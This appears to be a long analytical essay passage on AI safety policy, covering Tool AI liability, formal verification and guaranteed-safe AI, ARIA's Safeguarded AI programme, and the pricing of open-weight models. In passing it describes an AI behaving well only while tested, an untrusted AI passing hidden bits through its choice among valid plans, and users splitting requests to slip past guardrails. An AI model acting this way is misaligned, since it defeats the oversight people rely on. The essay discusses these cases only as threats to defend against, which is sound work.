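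Like Tegmark, Aguirre thinks it is worth accepting slower cures, and he adds that people could still build AGI later if they learned to control it. He responds to the commercial argument by proposing that the seller of an agent pay for all the harm it does, which might make a tool and a skilled person cheaper than the agent. This could work wherever the law applied. A company in a country without such a law could still sell the faster product, so Tool AI depends on restraint by more than one government.

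### Where would the law draw the line?

Turning a chatbot into an agent can take very little code. A program gives the model a goal, carries out the commands in its reply, reports the results and prompts it for the next step. Aguirre anticipates this by counting a system as passive only if it is very limited in its ability to act alone "even under modest modification". Few capable language models would pass that test today. People did run GPT-4 in such loops, but Aguirre says it isn't strongly autonomous, presumably because it wasn't competent enough to get far. The legal category would then depend on how competent the model was, and an update could move a product from one category to another.

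He concedes that it may be hard to make a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. Developers could train models to be poor planners, or to avoid questions about what to do, but many customers would prefer a model without those handicaps.

The law could still work with a vague boundary, because Aguirre puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that can't show that its system is passive would face strict liability. This seems a good approach for large companies with customers and assets to lose, but it is a poor one for somebody who downloads an open-weight model and adds the loop at home. The compute caps are easier to apply, but they limit size rather than autonomy, so a small, efficient agent could stay under them.

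### What if the tool is good at research?

A system that never acts can still tell a dangerous person what to do. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay published online by Keep The Future Human, points out that someone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find chemists and persuade them to help. A passive system expert in chemistry could remove that obstacle. Aguirre would therefore put stricter rules on a system expert in virology, even a narrow and passive one, and would restrict the public release of powerful models. Users could also ask a tool that is good at AI research how to build the AGI that the law forbids.

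LawZero's guardrail is meant to withhold any answer that makes a specified harm noticeably more likely. A user might get around it by splitting a plan into many harmless-looking questions whose answers each raise the risk only slightly. Bengio and colleagues assume that the total risk across all the answers stays acceptable, and their safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

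## How would an AI system be proved safe?

Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually back up developers' guarantees about their tools. Formal verification already provides such proofs for chip designs and some critical software. An engineer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. The engineer then builds a model, which describes the system and the conditions it will work in. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the system meets the specification in every condition the model allows. Each step follows a fixed rule, so a small program called a proof checker can confirm that the chain has no gaps.

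### Testing and its limits

AI companies mostly rely on testing. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, describes the two main methods. In an evaluation, testers ask a model a fixed set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can. Both methods can reveal a danger, but neither can show that there is none, because users will try prompts that no tester thought of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

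Testing can give a rough estimate of how often a system fails. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But this estimate holds only while driving conditions stay as they were during the test. Other drivers might become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them. An AI might also recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. A proof covers every case allowed by the mathematical model it is based on, including cases nobody has tried, but it doesn't cover anything outside that model.

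### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny neural network reads two sensors, *a* and *b*, and decides how far to open a valve on a boiler. It computes

y = ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a)

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Large networks can apply it millions of times. The engineers know that *a* is always between 0.4 and 0.6, and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. They want to show that *y* never exceeds 0.6.

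They could start with a test. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, y is 0.3, well under the limit. A million more tests would still leave infinitely many combinations untried. Interval bounds cover them all at once by carrying the whole range of each input through the calculation:

1. 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. 2a − b lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. These numbers are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them.
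3. ReLU(a) lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
4. y therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.

The result is sound, meaning that no permitted input can take y outside the range [−0.1, 0.7]. But it is loose, because both ReLU inputs are always positive, so the formula simplifies to y = a − b and the true range is [0.1, 0.5]. The last step reaches 0.7 by combining the largest 2a − b, which needs *a* to be 0.6, with the smallest ReLU(a), which needs *a* to be 0.4, although a sensor reading can't have both values at once.

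The engineers' requirement is therefore true, but interval bounds fail to prove it. The engineers can prove it by splitting the range of *a* in half and repeating the calculation for each half. This shows that y is at most 0.5 when *a* is between 0.4 and 0.5, and at most 0.6 when *a* is between 0.5 and 0.6. The two halves cover every permitted value, so the proof is complete. This technique, called branch and bound, soon requires a lot of computation. Halving the range of every input in a network with 100 inputs would produce more than 10³⁰ cases.

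The proof also depends on the input ranges. If a faulty sensor reported 0.9 for *a* while *b* was 0.1, y would be 0.8. The proof does not show that 0.6 is a safe setting for the valve either. To show that, the engineers would need a model of the boiler as well as the network.

### From outputs to consequences

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends formal verification from an AI's outputs to their effects on the world. Dalrymple and his co-authors, who include Bengio and Tegmark, use three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier determines whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that other people can check.

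In the mathematical version, the world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification assigns a value between 0 and 1, such as the chance of serious harm, to each pairing of an AI with a world model. The verifier calculates or bounds that value, and the AI qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. In Dalrymple's sample specification, the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.

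Dalrymple and colleagues grade the strength of each component on a separate scale. The numbers aren't comparable between columns, since 5 is the top grade for a world model but only a middle grade for a verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A panel of human judges | Improvised tests |
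| 2 | A learned model that people can test against known scientific models | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the AI's responses |
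| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | Automated attacks that also use the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, starting where trouble is most likely |
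| 8 | – | – | A search with a known limit on how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

Verifiers at levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. At levels 6 and 7, the search would eventually reach every input, but if it were stopped early, nobody would know how much it had missed. The paper therefore recommends level 8 or higher when a strong guarantee is needed. The proof about the valve would reach level 10 because a person can follow it in a few minutes, but its specification, a limit on one number, would reach only level 3. A high grade for the verifier can't make up for a specification that leaves out the harm people care about.

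"Harm" is hard to define, and a chatbot's advice may hurt someone through a long series of events that no one can fully model. Narrower requirements are easier to specify, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers can also specify how a whole system should behave without specifying every part. Nobody has formally defined what it means for a car to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to define using positions and distances.

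World models will contain mistakes, and even a small error rate can ruin a long guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI that has a proof for *n* steps will meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If an AI has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step, its chance of causing no harm is at least 90% over 100 steps, but that minimum falls to 37% over 1,000. These are minimums because not every error causes harm. The drop is why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time and checking it again before it continues.

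A world model can also be vague without being wrong. It might predict only that a machine will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof can use that limit without the exact temperature, as *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains. To model people, engineers could list a range of things someone might do and require the AI to be safe for all of them. Like the interval bounds on the valve, such a model can be sound but loose. If it allows for too many possibilities, there will be many safe actions that the verifier can't prove safe.

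### Following one proposed action

Under this framework, the AI can only propose actions, and the verifier passes on or blocks each one. Dalrymple suggests electricity grids as one application, so imagine an AI that decides when to charge a large battery in a town whose only power line can carry 100 megawatts (MW). The world model predicts that the town will use between 80 and 95 MW over the next five minutes, with at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of using more. The specification allows the AI at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an overload.

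Electricity is cheap at that moment, so the AI proposes charging at 10 MW. The line might then have to carry 105 MW. The world model doesn't show that this is unlikely enough, so the gatekeeper blocks the proposal. Charging might have been harmless, since the town may end up using only 85 MW. But the gatekeeper needs evidence that an action is safe, and doesn't approve one just because it would probably turn out fine.

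The AI then proposes 4 MW. The line will now carry at most 99 MW unless the town uses more than the model predicts, and the chance of that is within the limit. In one design Dalrymple describes, the gatekeeper must also check that a simple backup controller could bring the system to a safe state after the action. Here the backup can stop the charging at once, so the gatekeeper allows the action.

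If the gatekeeper can't finish its check in time, the backup takes over. This is safe because the gatekeeper approves each step only after confirming that the backup could recover from the resulting state. Engineers therefore don't have to predict everything the AI might do in a day.

Once the charging starts, a monitor compares the town's actual consumption with the world model. If consumption rises above 95 MW, either something rare has happened or the model is wrong. The monitor then switches control to the backup, which stops the charging while the line still has about 1 MW to spare. The gatekeeper can't provide this protection alone because it relies on the same world model, which may be wrong.

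### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Formal proofs take so much skilled labour that this approach needs AI to produce most of them. But an AI trying to escape human control might present an invalid proof as valid. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a simple program can check whether a proof is valid, and even a very intelligent AI can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

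Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With ten symbols, there are 10⁵⁰ strings of length 50. A checker only has to make sure each step of the finished proof follows the rules, so a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. One checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, has only 300 lines of code, so an expert can examine all of it, which nobody can do with a large AI model. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

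In the valve example, an AI might search for a good way to split the range of *a*. The checker would only need to confirm that the pieces cover the full range and that the sums are right. If a dishonest AI left out the values between 0.5 and 0.6, the checker would find the gap.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to get much better at searching for proofs, partly by breaking large proofs into smaller ones. A proof that involves 40 choices with two options each has about a trillion possible combinations. Splitting it into two separate proofs with 20 choices each reduces the total to about two million. Programmers already do something similar when they split large programs into small functions and have an informal argument for why each one works.

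A valid proof would be useless if it proved the wrong statement. If an AI helped write a specification with a hidden gap, it could produce a valid proof that a dangerous system met that specification. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to keep control of the specification, though AI could help them find gaps.

They would also like software to carry its own proof, an idea George Necula proposed in 1998. A computer would check the proof before running the program. Special hardware would run only programs that had a proof, so even a malicious user couldn't run a downloaded model on a protected chip without one. They apply the same idea to machines that could cause physical harm. A terrorist planning a biological attack might need an AI to design a virus, a laboratory machine to make its DNA and drones to spread it. Each machine would operate only if given a proof of safety.

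They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them. Control over the chips could also help governments limit how fast AI advances. This would require a worldwide standard, since a terrorist could otherwise use unprotected machines.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect, controversially, that the most powerful systems people deploy will not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify easily. A network would learn how to do a task, and another AI would translate what it had learned into an ordinary program with a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues, in a paper that Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote, would instead let the network remain a black box and check its outputs against a world model. They note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and that describing what an AI's actions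 would do might likewise be easier than understanding how the AI chooses them. The paper presents the two approaches as complementary.

Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that people can be sure of controlling AGI only if it is proved safe. They argue that computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable and hostile AI may find. But a proof may exist that nobody has found, as the valve's first, failed calculation shows. Their argument supports demanding proofs where the danger is extreme, but it doesn't show that every system without a proof is unsafe, or that anyone can write a specification broad enough for AGI. Critics also doubt that proofs about computers can be extended to the physical world.

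### Britain's attempt to build the tools

The British research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to developing these methods, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. In Dalrymple's original plan, copies of a frontier model, limited to roughly human ability, would read scientific papers and data and draft world models and specifications. Experts would review every change, as programmers review one another's code. Developers would then train another AI, possibly far more capable than people, to do a particular job in a way that was easy to verify. They could deploy it only if the checker accepted a proof that the risk stayed below the agreed limit in every situation the world model allowed.

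The programme had three technical areas:

- The first would build a common language for world models, specifications and proofs, along with a checker.
- The second would train AI to write the models, search for the proofs and control the final system.
- The third would apply the tools to problems such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

ARIA wanted to publish the basic tools openly but keep the machine-learning work secret, because success would also make AI easier to misuse.

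Dalrymple hoped this would give the leading developers and states a way out of the race. They would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees, until those systems could defend people against dangerous AI. In his simplified model, cooperation becomes stable if the whole process takes less than 15 years and the verified systems provide more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. Both numbers depend on assumptions about how the competitors weigh profit against risk, but they illustrate why the plan had to move quickly and produce useful systems along the way, since participants wouldn't accept a safe system that was useless for decades.

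In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second technical area. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so companies would probably develop many of the necessary skills without a special programme. ARIA later dropped its planned call for applications in physical systems. The projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chatbot. The plan assumed that dangerous models might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

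Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI to building tools, and it now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This is a much more modest answer to the race than the original plan, because better-protected software could limit the damage from a dangerous AI but wouldn't stop anyone from building one.

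The new tools should let many AI agents work on models and proofs in parallel, while a small trusted checker verifies the results. When an ordinary step-by-step proof is too hard to find, an AI could search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is easier to check than to find. For a controller meant to keep a machine stable, the certificate might be a measure of the machine's distance from a safe state, with evidence that this distance always shrinks.

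ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The containment work is relevant to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show people unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. For instance, someone checking a proof that an AI agent can't leave its test environment would need to know whether the proof's model of the environment includes every connection to the internet.

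## How far do proofs of safety reach today?

Engineers can prove strong properties of small programs and tiny neural networks, and weaker properties of somewhat larger networks. Their tools are far from able to handle frontier models. AI is making proofs easier to produce, but it helps much less with deciding what to prove or with describing the world the proof is about.

### Verified software

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues published their proof in 2009, seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had taken roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years.

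The American military research agency DARPA later put seL4 and other verified components into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and had skilled attackers try to break in. Ammann reports that the components withstood the attacks. She adds that proofs have scaled poorly to larger systems, which helps explain why most software still relies on testing.

### Verified neural networks

A network is harder to verify than an ordinary program because nobody chose its weights for reasons a proof could follow. If a verifier can't tell in advance which of 50 ReLUs will output zero, it may have to consider 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Good methods rule out most of them in bulk. But the general problem is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, so every known method that always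 reaches an answer takes exponentially long in the worst case.

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools that competed on 25 sets of problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. In the main track, the winning tool proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. These are some of the networks from both tracks:

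| Network | Parameters | What a proof would show |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable throughout a region of possible states |
| Safety certificates for simple machines | 1,000–4,000 | A machine that starts in a safe state remains in one |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the same label |
| Power grid predictor | 4,000–680,000 | Its settings nearly respect the grid's limits when demand varies a little |
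| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A picture keeps its label when its pixels change very slightly |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label when one or more pixels change slightly |

The most useful properties have been proved for the smallest networks. A proof about the drone covers every state in a region. A proof about VGG16 covers only small changes to one picture, so it doesn't show that the network would recognise another picture of the same object.

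The vision transformers matter because large language models use the same basic design. To make them verifiable, researchers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one component with a simpler one. The resulting models labelled only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on this year's contest in Lisbon, which again compared verification tools by their speed and the size of network they can handle. Other researchers have begun to verify small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests on transformers with up to 265,000 parameters, and the largest took about 54 seconds per input. The same method worked on BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million parameters. When the model classified film reviews as positive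 or negative, the method certified at least 27 of 30 samples against very small changes to the input.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG16 and about 40,000 times as many as BERT-tiny. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that even a model with a few billion parameters is "wildly larger" than anything the tools can usefully verify. He maintains a popular program for testing software and describes himself as a friend of formal verification. The tools have improved since then, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (October 2026) still described the opacity of language models as a fundamental challenge for certification.

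Extra hardware won't easily close this gap. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the verifier's working data took up about a thousand times as much memory as the weights. They also ran a verifier on a network with about a billion weights, but only to measure memory use, and that network had just one hidden layer. Deeper networks are also harder to verify. When they used the interval bounds from the valve example for some inner layers, the result hardly changed in a two-layer network, but it shifted by more than 5 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. Such bounds are sound but too loose to prove much.

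The sentence classifiers come closest to what people want from a safe chatbot. One of them identifies questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Researchers reworded the sentences, drew a box around the resulting numbers, and used verification software to check whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Nobody verified the language model that produces the numbers, and a proof doesn't cover wording whose numbers fall outside the box. A company could still use such a classifier to screen messages before they reach a larger model, as its designers suggest.

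Verifiers make mistakes too. The runner-up in 2025 gave five answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with each positive result, so that a separate checker can catch such errors.

### What AI-written proofs change

Proof checkers are useful for training AI because they give immediate feedback that is hard to cheat. A program can pass a set of tests by handling only those tests, but a proof has to cover every case, as Dalrymple pointed out in his 2025 interview with ARIA.

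AI systems have quickly become better at writing formal proofs. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal mathematics, the best success rate rose from 26% to 63% in roughly the year to early 2025. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, tested whether existing language models could write a program that meets a formal specification and prove that it does. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, a language where the model must supply more of the proof itself.

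In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, some with Lean proofs. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a mathematician only has to check that the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim, not verify each step of the argument. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because its objects have exact definitions and nobody needs a model of the physical world.

Writing code is still easier for AI than proving it correct. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, a job that would take a person between two and 17 weeks. That code came without a proof. If AI writes unverified code faster than it writes proofs, the share of the world's software with a proof could fall even as proofs become easier to produce.

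Making proofs easier to produce mainly helps the verifier, one of the framework's three components. People can still specify the wrong thing. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even if an AI points out this case, somebody still has to recognise that the empty list is not what they wanted.

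AI helps even less with the world model. It can draft equations for a power grid, but only measurements can show whether the real grid follows them. Critics therefore worry that enough help with modelling will arrive only with superintelligence, which would be too late. Supporters reply that AI already assists programmers and that mathematical modelling is similar work. They are probably right about drafting the equations, but the measurements and experiments will still take time.

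### ARIA's progress

ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award in late 2025, shortly before applications closed, because frontier models were improving so fast. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants.

Work on the world models has been slower and has relied more on people. One ARIA team studies the supply of medicines, where a safe AI planner could cut costs and get more drugs delivered on time. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and picked out the most promising applications. The interviews were necessary because a theorem prover can't supply facts such as how a warehouse handles a late shipment. The team is now working with companies to build and test the applications. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't yet show that a gatekeeper can safely control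 a real supply chain.

The cybersecurity projects should produce clearer results. ARIA asks teams to build software ready for real use, to state which kinds of attack their proofs cover, and to work in eight-week cycles. An independent team then attacks each verified system, which is a sensible way to test whether the proofs' assumptions hold outside the laboratory. The funding call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each building team and £2 million to £3 million to the attackers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026).

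Dalrymple preferred a verified firewall as the first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent data along their own wires, but many of these connections now run over the open internet. A firewall that handles only such connections is small enough to specify precisely, and its failure could harm a great many people.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Sceptics doubt that proofs can extend much beyond software, because physics, biology and society don't come with complete sets of rules. If a safety proof required a full simulation of everyone an AI might affect, nobody would ever produce one. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated only 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with about two billion atoms, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Gathering the data to start simulating a person would also be hard,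 since a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

Supporters reply that most proofs need far less detail. They cite a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in a simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, but adding three imaginary springs made the simulation good enough for the robot to beat most people. This example shows that a simple model can be useful, but a safety proof needs a model that is also sound, and nobody proved how far the springs could differ from real rubber.

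Developers of driverless cars use formal methods to check parts of the software, but after years of heavy investment no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Supporters of safety proofs accept that chatbots are a poor fit, since nobody can describe every way a sentence might affect its reader. They would rather start with power grids, supply chains and industrial processes, which engineers already understand fairly well.

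This reply justifies the method for a valuable set of narrow uses, but not the hope of proving that a general-purpose agent is safe wherever people deploy it.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework doesn't solve the problem, because people have to trust that the world model matches reality instead of trusting the AI. He would rather researchers worked directly on the threats, by asking what could go wrong and why.

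His opponents answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down for others to inspect. A company that tests a chatbot assumes that users will behave roughly like its testers, but it may not state this assumption in its results.

Written assumptions are an advantage when there are few of them. The battery controller in the small town depended on a forecast of demand, the capacity of one power line and a working backup, and an engineer could check all of these in a day. A model of a national economy might contain thousands of assumptions, and a reviewer could easily miss a false one. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Engineers must study the threats before they can write a good specification, and Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be used alongside other methods.

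### Who decides what counts as harm?

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesisers should work only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and said it would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material inside people does.

Supporters have a simpler rule in mind. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it makes nothing else. Engineers could plausibly prove this, because comparing two sequences requires no biology. But the board could misjudge which sequences are dangerous, and scientists would have to wait for approval before trying a new one.

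Another suggestion is to block any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells. This would also block some useful gene therapies. As with a loose bound, people would accept a rule that forbids too much in order to get one they can prove.

A specification can also leave out a harm that nobody considered. Suppose an untrusted AI proposes a delivery schedule, and about a thousand schedules meet all the rules. The AI could send about ten bits of hidden information to an accomplice through its choice among them. Engineers can prevent this by adding rules until only one schedule is correct and requiring a proof that it is the only one. The AI can then only give the right answer or refuse, which conveys one bit at most. This works for well-defined planning problems, but nobody could write rules that leave only one acceptable essay or business strategy.

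### Does the proof describe the real machine?

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out software failures caused by certain coding mistakes, but it didn't cover the physical landing or even a short circuit in the computer. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave most of the risk.

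A buyer also needs to know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. A manufacturer could supply a valid proof about one DNA synthesiser and deliver another with a secret modification. The problem is worse for online services, because customers can't see which model is answering them. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant chips could tie a proof to a particular device. Ammann lists this among her programme's open problems and says existing techniques need further work, so for now somebody has to inspect the hardware.

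Human behavior is an even larger gap in proofs of safety. No proof about a login system prevents an employee from giving away a password. Supporters of verification can fairly reply that closing off some routes still makes an attack harder. That is a good reason to verify a kernel or a firewall, but it is a much weaker claim than Tegmark and Omohundro's claim about controlling AGI.

### What if rivals don't verify?

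Suppose ten companies run equally risky AI systems, and one switches to a verified system with no risk. The total risk falls by a tenth at most. If the verified system is slower and the company's customers move to the other nine, the total may hardly fall. Hatfield-Dodds expects this kind of problem with any plan to replace machine learning with verified software, because he doubts that such software can match machine learning at what it does best.

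A mandatory standard would remove the reward for skipping verification. A government could require a proof for any AI that directly controls a power grid, and apply the rule to foreign suppliers as well. Checking a proof takes little work, so the regulator wouldn't have to trust the supplier. But it would need a specification that experts accept and a way to confirm that the supplier installed the verified system. Such a rule would also do little to slow the race, because it wouldn't apply to a company that trained a superintelligence for its own research.

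Verified defences don't depend on rival companies cooperating. A power station whose firewall has no exploitable flaws is partly protected from the AI systems of all ten companies. A proof that certain bugs are absent helps only the defender, whereas AI that searches for bugs also helps attackers. Verified software could also protect AI companies' models from theft, which would make it harder for a rival to benefit from a leader's caution.

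The defences would have to cover enough of the important systems, because attackers can look for the weakest one. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* compares the task to the worldwide effort to fix computers before the year 2000. Operators would also need to install the new software and update the proofs whenever they changed it. Even then, a firewall couldn't stop an AI from deceiving people or helping someone design a pathogen.

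Tools built to protect a power station may also make the AI models that threaten it more capable. ARIA plans to publish the tools openly, and Dalrymple expects frontier companies to use them to train the next generation of models.

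## Do open models spread the economic value of AI?

Supporters of open models make an economic argument as well as a safety one. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should push its price down towards the cost of the computing needed to run it. Businesses and countries would then depend less on a few suppliers, and developers would gain less from being first. The evidence is strongest for the claim that access becomes cheap and weakest for the claim that developers would gain less from being first.

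### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is lenient towards open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

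Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, which left Kimi almost 8 points behind. That was also the average gap over the whole period, and about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The time open models take to match the leading model shrank until 2025 and has since grown slightly. On a test of graduate-level science, it fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Epoch's average lag for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

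The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates of six to seven months for hacking skills and about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

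Even so, open models have become good enough for much more paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025. They think Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

### Does openness lower prices?

Openness clearly lets more companies sell the same model. In 2025, 16 companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price. Nagle and Yue calculate that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models that summer and $0.23 for open ones. (Tokens are the small pieces of text a model processes.)

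The difference matters to heavy users. The American telephone company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026). At those average prices, that volume would cost about $31 million a year with closed models and $4 million with open ones. AT&T already runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year.

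Nagle and Yue think competition is the main reason for the price gap, but their evidence for this is thin. Among open models, the correlation between price and the number of sellers was only −0.23, so the number of sellers accounted for about 5% of the variation in price. Differences in the models' size and running costs could matter more.

It is also unclear how far open models push down the price of closed ones. In Nagle and Yue's data, prices within each family of models hardly moved between May and September 2025. A year later, Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reported a drop in the average price paid by developers who use its service to reach many models. The average fell because developers moved to cheaper models, including closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano. It would have stayed flat if they had kept using the same mix.

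Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that the price of performance equal to GPT-4's fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla gives open models much of the credit, saying that cheap releases from Meta and DeepSeek forced competitors to respond. But chips and software also became more efficient in those years, and Mozilla's comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of open models. A better sign of pressure on the closed companies is that OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper versions of their flagship models in September 2026, during what Infostart calls a price war with Chinese rivals.

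### How much could users save?

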